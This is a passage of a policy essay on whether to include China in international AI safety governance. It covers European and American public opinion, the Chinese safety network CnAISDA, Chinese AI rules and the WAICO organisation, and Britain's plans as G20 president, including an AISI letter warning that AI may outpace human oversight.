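Most of the Europeans surveyed like China more than Americans do, but few of them trust it to regulate AI. Poles trust it no more than Americans do. Europeans do not think better of China's record on rights either. In a Pew survey, 90% of Germans said the Chinese government did not respect its people's freedoms, compared with 85% of Americans. Trust in Beijing is a particularly poor explanation for France's support for including China. The French government tried to bring Xi to Évian, though the French public trusts China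 on AI only slightly more than the American public does.

Pew found that only 21% of French people trusted the United States to regulate AI, barely more than trusted China, whereas Poles were almost three times as likely to trust the United States as China. People who trust neither power have a good reason to want rules that bind both. This fits the idea that Europe's exposure to both powers' systems makes it favour including China, though Pew did not ask whether China should attend a summit or sign a treaty.

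European distrust of America has grown since then. *How Trump is making China great again* describes a November 2025 poll of 25,949 people in 21 countries, run by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, with Oxford University. Only 16% of EU citizens and 25% of Britons called the United States an ally. According to IBTimes UK, 45% of Europeans in the same poll considered China a necessary partner.

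In another poll in March 2026, of at least 1,000 adults in each of six EU countries, an average of 36% named the United States as a threat to Europe and 29% named China, according to bne IntelliNews' *Europeans fear Washington more than Beijing for the first time, Politico reports* (2026). By May, 74% of EU citizens had an unfavourable view of the United States, up 14 points from the previous autumn, according to AFP's *Negative views of US jump among Europeans* (2026).

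The European preference for including China predates Donald Trump's return to office, which has probably strengthened it. Sunak invited China to Bletchley while Joe Biden was president. In June 2023 the American scholar Charles Kupchan warned that a transatlantic consensus on China would be hard to sustain, citing a poll in which many Europeans saw China more as a "necessary partner" than as a rival, according to Responsible Statecraft (2023).

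Dependence also gives Europeans a reason to maintain good relations with the United States. The EU joined Pax Silica less than two months after that May poll. ECFR found that most Europeans doubted the EU could deal with either Washington or Beijing on equal terms, and governments in that position often hedge.

Fear of AI does not explain the difference, because Americans are more worried about AI than the British, French or Germans but are not the keenest on a treaty with China. In Pew's 2025 survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 39% of Britons, 35% of French people and 29% of Germans. In a separate survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries, half of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% of people in the continental countries, according to Social Europe's *Europeans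 Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*.

Military geography probably matters more, because American forces might one day have to fight China over Taiwan, while Europeans worry mostly about Russia. Ukraine and South Korea were the only countries in ECFR's poll where majorities saw China as a rival or an adversary. Few people view China favourably in some neighbouring countries, including Japan, India (23%) and South Korea (28%).

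Not everyone outside the United States leans towards inclusion, although many people in poorer countries are more comfortable with China than Europeans are. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that in seven middle-income countries Pew surveyed in 2026, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. Distance from China explains only part of the difference in attitudes, since 73% of people in Singapore see China favourably, while most people in Germany, which is much farther away, do not.

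### Law and unanimity

European governments are used to settling their disputes through treaties and shared institutions. Bergmann (2025), of CSIS in Washington, recalls Robert Kagan's description of Americans as martial and Europeans as pacifist, and thinks their outlooks are further apart now than at any time since the invasion of Iraq. If these legal habits decided the matter, Europeans would prefer universal forums, regardless of who else belongs to them.

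Some groups outside the United States lean towards including China, particularly those in Paris and Geneva. The British public also favours international rules on AI. In October 2023 YouGov found that 78% of Britons supported a global watchdog for AI and 60% a treaty banning AI smarter than people, according to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). ControlAI commissioned the poll and campaigns for such a treaty, and its published results do not include views on China taking part.

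Britain's government has been more selective. It invited China to Bletchley to discuss frontier AI but refused to sign the broader Paris declaration. It seems to have invited China for a particular purpose, not on the principle that everyone should be included.

The EU, too, sometimes starts with a smaller group of countries. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to work on AI safety with Canada, Britain and other allies, The News International reported. Tudorache also wanted the democracies to agree first. People who believe in international law may want China included from the start, or they may want democracies to draft the law before China joins.

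EU governments must agree unanimously on foreign policy, which has at times prevented a common position on China, according to the Atlantic Council. The Council says the United States shifted from engaging China to balancing against it in 2017, and that the EU's shift has been slower and less consistent. The unanimity rule helps explain the delay, because one government can stop the others from taking a harder line. But the rule applies to ministers, so it does little to explain why a research institute in Paris or Oxford recommends talks.

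### Trade and research ties

Europe and the United States disagreed over China before frontier AI existed. *EU–US–China Security Relations* traces the dispute to 2005, when Europeans considered selling arms to China, and the United States objected. The study attributes the trouble since then to China's growing power in trade, lost trust between Europe and the United States, and the wish of some important EU states to keep privileged relations with China.

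If trade were the main reason for favouring inclusion, Europeans would become less friendly to China when trade goes badly, and governments would be keener on inclusion than campaigners, who have no trade at stake. Trade has influenced governments, and Macron wanted Xi at Évian mainly to discuss it. But China's $350 billion trade surplus with the EU has also made European leaders more hostile. Many member states have become China hawks while others still put economic opportunity first, according to Brookings' *Between Washington and Beijing*. An EU–China summit in July 2025 was so tense that it produced only a joint statement on climate change, but that statement suggests the two sides can discuss a common danger during a trade dispute.

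The second prediction does worse. French campaigners have asked for more than the French government has, and they have no exports to protect.

Research ties with China look like a more promising explanation for the universities, particularly in Britain, although American researchers have worked with China even more. MERICS cites a database with 64,325 AI publications by Chinese and American co-authors between 2010 and 2021, nearly three times as many as British and American researchers wrote together. If joint research made people favour inclusion, Washington should have many advocates for it. Britain may still depend more on Chinese partners as a share of its research, and individual scientists have a personal reason to keep contacts open. MERICS found that research groups and individuals drive the collaboration more than formal institutional partnerships.

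Disclosed funding does not suggest a Chinese or commercial motive either. GovAI and the Centre for Future Generations rely mainly on Western philanthropies, and one of GovAI's funders also paid for Remler's work on tougher export controls. The German Federal Foreign Office supported MERICS's report on research ties, which described German work with a Chinese military university and could have embarrassed a government that wanted smooth relations with Beijing. Disclosure is too patchy to rule out financial influence, but the two camps do not differ clearly in the funding they disclose.

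### The audience in Washington

American institutes want to be heard in Congress, where members of both parties distrust China. Among voters, Republicans distrust China much more than Democrats do. In January 2026, 44% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats called China an enemy, according to Pew Research Center. Both figures had fallen by about 15 points since spring 2024.

In a May 2026 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans for American Compass, a conservative think tank, 58% wanted a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. The poll classed 39% as China hawks because they saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports. Even so, more respondents wanted Trump to seek a deal with Xi to increase economic cooperation than wanted him to take a hard line. A June 2025 poll published by the Committee of 100, a civic group that works on US-China relations,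 also found fairly broad support for cooperating with Beijing, according to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026).

Those figures suggest that public opinion does not force Washington institutes to reject talks. Pressure from politicians is a better explanation. Someone who proposes joint work with Chinese institutions risks a hostile letter from a senator, and GovAI received one over a much milder subject. If this is right, we would expect Americans who favour talks to take care to sound tough, and many do, including Chan, Stokes and Remler. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, polled 1,000 voters for *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Sagatelova and Guha, 2026), which presents even a less confrontational policy as a way to compete.

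Carnegie is the most obvious exception. Singer, who defended the Bletchley invitation, also convenes unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. Carnegie takes no institutional positions, which probably gives its researchers more freedom than those at institutes that do. Meeting Chinese experts regularly may also have persuaded Singer that talks are useful, though people who already think so are more likely to organize them.

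Politicians' hostility explains the tone of American arguments better than it explains the arguments' substance. Remler's doubts about Chinese law and Dodge and Hochberg's doubts about inspection are real arguments, and a need to please Congress would not make them wrong. Arcesati, speaking to an audience in Brussels rather than to Congress, raised some of the same concerns.

### Free-riders or neutral observers

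A China hawk might say that Europeans are free-riding, enjoying the protection of a lead over China that the United States pays for while trading with Beijing and proposing rules that would mostly restrain American companies. This is partly true, since Europe would give up less than the United States under a treaty on the most powerful systems, and France has a commercial interest in reducing American dominance. But Britain pays for AISI, whose tests of American models also benefit Americans, and the EU's AI Act applies to Mistral as well as to OpenAI.

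The same suspicion of self-interest applies to Washington. American developers gain from a policy of staying ahead, and arms manufacturers are among the donors to CNAS and CSIS. A financial interest in a policy is a reason to check the argument for it, but it doesn't show whether China would keep an agreement.

Some Europeans believe that distance from the race gives them a clearer view of it, and it may help a little. A researcher in Cambridge can question whether China is racing to build AGI with less fear of being accused of helping an adversary. But Europe buys technology from both sides, so it is hardly neutral, and Europeans have misjudged China before. Oertel (2025) describes how China's growing assertiveness forced them to face their "illusions about normative influence and innovation supremacy". Oertel directs ECFR's Asia programme and previously worked in Berlin on transatlantic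 China policy for the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation. People who expect Beijing to adopt European rules on AI could be making the same mistake.

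## Whether inclusion has changed what China does

China regulates AI in its own way, but Chinese scientists and companies have taken up several Western ideas about AI safety since 2023. Advocates of inclusion would like to count this as a success, but that requires evidence that China's conduct has changed and that inclusion helped to change it.

### How China got a safety institute

The advocates' best example is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) wrote its fullest history, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, after interviewing dozens of people and reading hundreds of Chinese documents and news reports. They also give plenty of evidence of CnAISDA's limits.

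A few well-connected experts built it. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises China's cabinet and chaired the committee that wrote, in a 2021 document on AI ethics, that people must always keep control of AI. Zeng Yi signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The former diplomat Fu Ying runs a centre at Tsinghua University that has long held talks with American think tanks. All four knew foreign experts in the field well.

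After Britain and the United States announced their own institutes at Bletchley, some of these Chinese experts began to want one too. The first public sign came at a conference in Beijing in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after comments by the US-based AI researcher Max Tegmark. In July the Communist Party's leaders set a goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some put up websites presenting themselves as it. CnAISDA first appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit.

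Its eight founding members were all existing institutions: Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two bodies close to the industry ministry, CAICT and CCID. Putting them in one network meant the government didn't have to choose one over the others.

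CCID is an unusual part of CnAISDA. It coordinates more than twenty organizations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and has a branch that serves military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support or to speak for developers. A China hawk would worry more about the military work. British testers who joined a CnAISDA project could have to deal with CCID, or with the Beijing Academy, which is on the American Entity List.

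### What CnAISDA can and cannot do

In 2025 CnAISDA had no staff, research team or budget of its own. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. AISI, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and soon had more than 100 full-time staff.

CnAISDA can represent China abroad and bring experts together, and its leaders can take what they hear to the ministries they advise. It does not set rules for developers or test models itself, though some of its members do test them. Its standing with the government is vague. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that Fu said it had government support and that an official at China's economic planning agency confirmed this. The article shares much of its material with Singer and colleagues' paper.

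Its founders presented it slightly differently at home and abroad. "Safety" comes before "development" in the English name and after it in the Chinese one. The English version of the document they handed out in Paris called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version called only for early warnings. Singer and colleagues reproduce both versions. The difference matters a little, because a threshold would commit someone to deciding in advance what level of danger is unacceptable.

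By July 2026 CnAISDA was still mainly holding meetings. That month it gathered more than 70 people, including members of British and Dutch delegations, for a private evening discussion in Shanghai, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Yao listed loss of control among the main risks and presented his team's work on automated testing. A researcher from the Shanghai laboratory explained a scale for rating how well developers handle safety. The institute still described CnAISDA as a network and a "platform for dialogue and cooperation".

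### Cause or coincidence

Singer and colleagues conclude that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty, as long as they suit the receiving country's interests. They say Chinese experts encountered the ideas abroad and adapted them to their government's aims. They also give Bletchley some of the credit, because the presence of senior Chinese figures there helped make AI safety a respectable policy subject in Beijing, though still a lower priority than economic growth.

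This is better evidence for engagement than for inclusion. The open letters and unofficial dialogues that first brought these experts together did not require a government to invite China. Even at Bletchley, the Chinese experts took their model from the new British and American institutes, which the two governments would presumably have announced whether or not Wu Zhaohui attended.

Chinese concern about AI also predates the summit. Some Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophic risks by the late 2010s. Xi Jinping said in 2018 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, as Tom Abram points out in his ISDP interview. China published its Global AI Governance Initiative, its own plan for international rules, a few weeks before Bletchley.

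The invitation may still have sped things up. The summit led to the international scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio, whose advisory panel Zeng joined. Experts who want a Chinese safety institute can also argue for one more easily if their government has signed a declaration on AI safety. But France, a founding member of the network of safety institutes, did not mention that advanced AI might be hard to control when it announced its own institute in January 2025, while CnAISDA took up the most serious risks. The people who founded each institute seem to have mattered more than how many international bodies the country belonged to.

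Singer and colleagues think Beijing backed CnAISDA mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, and less because it feared AI. This gives some support to advocates of inclusion, since a country that wants to take part may create an institution to do so. But such an institution will be designed for attending meetings, and CnAISDA has mostly done that.

### What China's leaders have said

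The way Chinese leaders talk about AI has changed a good deal since Bletchley. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". In July 2026 Xi spoke publicly about the risk of losing control of AI, apparently for the first time. He also called for new laws, systems to monitor risks and ways to respond to emergencies.

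Xi's meaning is less clear. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, one of five specialists who discussed the speech in DigiChina's *Forum*, noted that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, or a preference for Chinese technology. She was not sure that China's leaders worried, as Western safety researchers do, about AI acting against human intentions. The day before the speech, an essay in the party's main theory journal had treated human control broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power.

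In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for quickly setting up a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that same week that Chinese policymakers still mostly regarded AI as powerful but governable.

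The party's theory journal, Qiushi, went much further in November. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

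An essay in Qiushi shows what officials can acceptably say, and often what they will soon hear more of, but it doesn't require anyone to act. This one came three years after the Bletchley summit and about two months after Xi and Trump agreed on their AI dialogue, so Bletchley is not the most obvious explanation for it.

### Binding rules and voluntary promises

China has had binding rules on AI since 2021. Companies and laboratories have also made voluntary safety promises, which cover different things from the rules. The table draws on Abram, Singer and colleagues, and AI Frontiers.

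| Date | Step | Binding | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms | Yes | What people see online |
| 2022 | Rules on deepfakes | Yes | Labelling synthetic content |
| July 2023 | Rules on generative AI | Yes | Politically sensitive content, training data |
| December 2024 | Commitments by 17 companies | No | Frontier AI risks |
| July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework | No | Frontier AI risks |
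| 2025 | Rules on labelling AI-generated content | Yes | Visible and hidden labels |

The binding rules for companies deal with content, while the documents about catastrophe are voluntary. Abram attributes the focus on content to Beijing's priorities of social stability and party control over information. The 2023 rules, for instance, require developers to assess the safety of their models, but chiefly to stop chatbots from saying something politically sensitive. The final version was less strict than the draft because the government had begun to worry more about growth.

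The voluntary documents draw more clearly on foreign ones. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks stating how much risk would make them take action. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. That December, an industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry issued commitments that closely resembled the Seoul ones, and 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

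The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published its framework with Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy, and the two tested Chinese and foreign models against it. Earlier Chinese work had included little on deception by AI or on AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noticed that the Shanghai tests were much closer to British and American ones. The laboratory also used Inspect, AISI's testing software.

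Plans for more testing have followed. At a UN-backed summit in Geneva in July 2026, CAICT invited organizations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating AI models, according to Tanner and colleagues. But Singer and colleagues found the quality of Chinese evaluations hard to judge. Some evaluations measure whether a model harms China's image as well as whether it would help someone make a chemical weapon.

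China still has no binding rule on dangerous frontier models. The government announced plans for a general AI law in 2023, and Abram thought in July 2026 that adoption might still take some time. On 3 November the planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Until those rules exist, Chinese policy still fits the description given by Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who says it regulates what people do with AI and places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

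### Whether anyone enforces them

The Chinese state can enforce AI rules when it wants to. Its internet regulator registers algorithms and models and coordinates enforcement at several levels of government. This makes it harder to excuse the lack of comparable supervision for catastrophic risks by pointing to limited means. None of the specialists cited here describes a regulator stopping the release of a Chinese model because the model might help with a biological attack or escape control.

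Companies have also done little to enforce their own promises. None of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them when AI Frontiers assessed them in 2025, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. When the domestic commitments were renewed that July, under CnAISDA's name and with slightly more on frontier risks, DeepSeek was not among the signatories.

Zhipu is the most discouraging case for advocates of inclusion. It signed at Seoul before any other Chinese company and later signed the call for red lines. Yet in 2026 it published the weights of the model whose hacking abilities alarmed the House chairmen. CnAISDA's launch document had said that the world must be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". Chinese safety policy evidently made no difference here, even though a published model cannot be recalled.

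That could change. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, expected more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Arcesati mentioned press reports of possible restrictions on foreign access to Chinese open models, but did not know whether Beijing was worried about safety or about losing its technology. The distinction matters because a government that withholds a model to protect its technology may still give its own companies all of the model's dangerous capabilities.

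### A rival centre in Shanghai

While Chinese experts were trying to join the Western discussion on safety, their government was setting up its own organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will be an independent intergovernmental body with its headquarters in the city. WAICO will be outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), although Beijing usually says that the UN should lead on AI.

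Russia, Belarus and Serbia were the only European countries among the first 29 to sign the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (Reuters, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, 2026). Georgia signed on 31 July, the last day to join as a founding member (Georgia's Foreign Ministry, *Georgian Ambassador Signs Agreement on the Establishment of the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Seven other countries, including Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed on 30 or 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). Neither Britain nor any EU member was among these 37 countries. When China became the first country to ratify the agreement, in November, its foreign ministry referred to 38 founding members but did not list them (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua,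 2026).

In *WAICO emerges*, a commentary from a Hungarian university, Hárs (2026) attributes the EU's absence to its different approach to regulation and notes that official statements about WAICO hardly mentioned human rights. Serbia has received a lot of Chinese investment. Two days after the ceremony, the founding agreement was still not public, which gave other governments another reason to hold back.

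WAICO's stated aims include making AI safe, but its main planned tasks are harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a group of communications authorities in former Soviet countries. The Chinese foreign ministry said in November that WAICO would concentrate on practical help for developing countries. None of this duplicates the testing that AISI and its partners do. WAICO competes with the West mainly for influence over which technology and standards poorer countries adopt, and Schaefer saw it as a way to draw them towards Chinese AI.

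The organization is not yet a closed bloc. Kazakhstan signed in Shanghai less than a month after joining Pax Silica. Schaefer also pointed out that China's earlier attempts to found technology organizations had not been very successful, and she wanted to see a wider range of members before taking this one seriously.

Critics of inclusion can point to WAICO as a sign that China takes the seats it is offered and builds a rival organization anyway. The timing supports them, since Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO five months after France received a Chinese vice premier at the Paris summit in February 2025. Advocates can reply that the network of safety institutes had shut China out a few months before the summit. Their argument fits a pattern Hárs describes, in which China works through existing bodies where it has influence, such as the World Health Organization, and founds its own where Western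 countries won't share control, as it did with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

The advocates' reply is only partly convincing. Beijing seems to want WAICO to give it leadership among developing countries, and a place in a network of testing institutes would not have done that. Beijing probably would have proposed the organization anyway.

### What would count as influence

The simplest evidence that Bletchley changed China would be Chinese officials or documents crediting it. The closest is CnAISDA's launch document, which mentions "intergovernmental AI summits" and other countries' safety institutes as reasons to act, but it does not name Bletchley and it addressed a foreign audience in Paris. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, described China's work in July 2026 as carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative (China's Foreign Ministry, 2026). His account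 is weak evidence against outside influence, because a Chinese official would be very unlikely to credit Britain for a policy that bears Xi's name.

Borrowed wording and methods are more useful evidence, because they can show influence that nobody admits. The companies' commitments of December 2024 came seven months after the Seoul summit and closely resembled its text, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. A form of inclusion probably helped here, since China attended the ministers' meeting there and a Chinese company signed the Seoul commitments. The Shanghai laboratory's use of Inspect is an equally clear case of British influence, but it concerns testing, the subject from which Britain had excluded China at Bletchley. The laboratory could use Inspect because AISI had put the software online.

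Lu instead attributes the change in Beijing's tone to the progress of Chinese models. While the models lagged, their dangers seemed remote, and officials thought it was enough to regulate applications. Now that the models are close to the frontier, China has more reason to worry about them and to reassure foreign customers. If Lu is right, Chinese concern should have grown as the models improved, regardless of which summits China attended. The timing fits this quite well, because the strongest statements came in 2026, long after the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

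The promised AI law will be a better test of whether inclusion has changed what China does than any of the speeches. If it requires frontier developers to set danger thresholds like those agreed at Seoul, and lets a regulator stop a release that crosses them, advocates of inclusion could point to an idea that began at an international summit and became an enforceable Chinese rule. If the law mostly extends the existing controls on content, they will be able to point to the company pledges and CnAISDA, but to little that would have stopped Zhipu.

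## Whether Britain can broker between Washington and Beijing

Britain will have no say in China's AI law, but in December 2026 it takes over the presidency of the G20, to which both the United States and China belong. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the year to get members to agree on how people should keep control of AI. In September he said Britain could be an "honest broker" on the subject.

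A broker can carry messages between governments that refuse to meet, or it can host meetings, draft agreements and press everyone to sign. Washington and Beijing already talk to each other about AI and hardly need a messenger, so Britain's chances depend on whether they would accept it as a host and drafter.

### British policy on China since 2024

Conservative and Labour governments have both tried to guard against China while working with it on AI safety. In May 2024, when Rishi Sunak was prime minister, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ said Britain wanted to engage China on AI safety, climate change and trade. She also said that GCHQ devoted "more resource to China than any other single mission", according to a transcript from the agency's cyber security arm (NCSC, 2024).

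Labour kept this approach after it won the election that July. The new foreign secretary, David Lammy, visited Beijing in October 2024, and Keir Starmer met Xi Jinping at the G20 summit in Brazil a month later. In January 2026 Starmer became the first British prime minister in eight years to visit China. These visits repaired relations enough for Burnham to present Britain's ties with Beijing as an asset, but they did not produce an emergency line on AI, which the head of MI6 was still asking for in December 2026.

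Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that AISI "keeps the UK in touch with the US and China" as they develop more powerful agents. Its work with the Americans has involved joint tests and early access to unreleased models, but much less is public about its contacts with China. Members of a British delegation joined CnAISDA's private discussion in Shanghai in July 2026, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory uses AISI's public testing software. AISI does not appear to have announced an agreement with any Chinese institution, and the network of testing bodies it coordinates still does not include China. Burnham cites AISI's expertise as a reason to trust Britain as a broker, but Chinese officials probably know AISI mostly from what it publishes, whereas American officials have worked with it for three years.

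### The honest-broker claim and AISI's loss of access

On the eve of the UN General Assembly in New York, Burnham told reporters that Britain was "uniquely positioned to play a leadership role on AI" because of its relationships with the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, relaying a Politico report). He was about to meet Donald Trump for the first time as prime minister. Trump had acknowledged some of AI's risks but dismissed warnings of existential danger as a "HOAX", and Burnham promised to assure him that Britain's approach would be measured. Burnham also said that governments, rather than technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

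Three days after the meeting with Trump, it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), adds that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. That is a sensible precaution if a model can find unknown flaws in software, because a government that sees the model early can fix its own systems first. But the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports Trump saying that "globalist" organizations should not interfere in the development of American models, which sounds more like hostility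 to foreign testers in general.

The companies did not object. Kommersant reported that Anthropic restricted AISI's access to a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) took this as a sign that the administration was softening towards international work on AI safety. AISI had lost its early access for little more than two weeks, but the White House had achieved this with only a request, not a law or a formal order. Trump could make the request again if Britain proposed something he disliked at the G20. Around the time of the first request, he was also receiving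 Xi in Washington and agreeing to a regular dialogue on AI, so Britain's closest ally was limiting its cooperation with British testers while opening a new channel to China.

### The AISI letter

On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter about AI that helps to build its successors. Burnham read two passages from it to a committee of senior MPs the next day and then published it. Liam Byrne, an MP who questioned him, posted a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

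De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that some evidence showed this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without people. They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control it. They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be enough for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

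According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. The comparison depends on how OpenAI prices its own agents, so it is better evidence of how heavily the company uses them than of how much they achieve.

The letter gives Britain a reason to act soon, and it comes from people who have tested the models. It is less useful for persuading Beijing, because most of what AISI knows comes from American companies. Burnham's office said he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November and would speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI within days, but it did not mention any Chinese developer. Burnham told MPs that even people in the laboratories were becoming worried and thought governments should intervene. To act as a broker,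 Britain would want to know whether developers in Beijing and Hangzhou felt the same.

### The four principles of the Manchester Compact

Burnham gave the MPs four principles that he wanted to discuss with other governments. He called them the start of a conversation about "global guardrails". He evidently chose the word "guardrails" with Washington in mind. He pointed out that it was Trump's word, and said that if everybody used it, they would all be "talking the same language".

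His first principle is control "at every level", meaning that AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. This is probably the easiest principle to agree on, at least in words, and China's vice-minister said much the same at Bletchley. But, as Arcesati noted, in Beijing "control" can also mean political control. If the G20 left the word undefined, every government could sign without changing anything.

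The second principle, transparency, would require developers to tell governments and the public what they know about the risks and to report incidents quickly. Washington and Beijing have already promised to tell each other about incidents, but Britain is not part of that arrangement. Suppose a Chinese company discovered that a model it had published could break into hospital networks. It might warn Beijing, and Beijing might warn Washington, but neither government has promised to warn London. Of the Compact's four principles, transparency would add the most to what the two powers have already agreed.

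Burnham also wants independent experts to check whether developers are managing the risks, perhaps by working inside the laboratories. Some American companies have begun to allow this. Lin (2026) reports in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* that Anthropic has given six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, the same kind of access as its own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can make it withhold some kinds of information. Byrne complained to Burnham that the company had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence.

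The harder problem is whom the experts should be independent of. If every country appointed its own, the members of CnAISDA could inspect Chinese laboratories, but foreigners would have to trust people who answer to the Chinese state. If the experts came from abroad, Beijing would probably refuse, and so might Washington, which in September did not want even British testers to see American models first. Both governments might accept an arrangement in which each side used its own experts but followed common methods, though this would reassure other countries much less.

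Burnham called his last principle "AI for good", meaning that governments should seek the most benefit from AI while closing down the risks. He told MPs that developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors" and not make them available to bad ones. Taken strictly, this would rule out publishing the weights of a dangerous model, since nobody can choose who downloads it. Beijing might object, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models and its new organization in Shanghai exists partly to promote open-source AI. Lin reports that Alibaba said in August that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months. American politicians who want the US to compete in open models might object too. Britain could satisfy both with looser wording, but then the principle would do nothing about models like the one from Zhipu that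 alarmed the House chairmen.

Britain also has to explain why it has not applied these principles at home first. Despite pressure from MPs, it will seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), though EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) notes that it plans new cyber security reviews and legislation. A government that asks China to accept independent inspection would be more convincing if British law already required it. Britain does have reasons to wait, because a law of its own would cover few frontier developers and might discourage American companies from working with AISI.

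### The year before the Manchester summit

Burnham will take over the G20 presidency at the Miami summit in December and host the leaders in Manchester in November 2027. In between, Britain can call meetings and circulate drafts. King Charles has also been bringing people together on AI. A session at the palace is planned to follow work at Ditchley Park, a country house that hosts foreign policy conferences.

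Burnham has admitted that the world cannot wait until November 2027 to act. If AISI is even roughly right about the pace of development, the models that worry it now will be out of date by then. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) suggests that, judging by Burnham's first four months in office, his timeline could also shift dramatically.

### The MI6 chief's call for hotlines

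In a speech at the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the chief of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, proposed some narrower things that Britain could do with China. *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026* (Metreweli, 2026) describes the value of "quiet channels" to adversaries, who are often just as concerned about how the world is changing. A year earlier, in her first speech as chief, she had called China "a central part of the global transformation" then under way (Metreweli, 2025).

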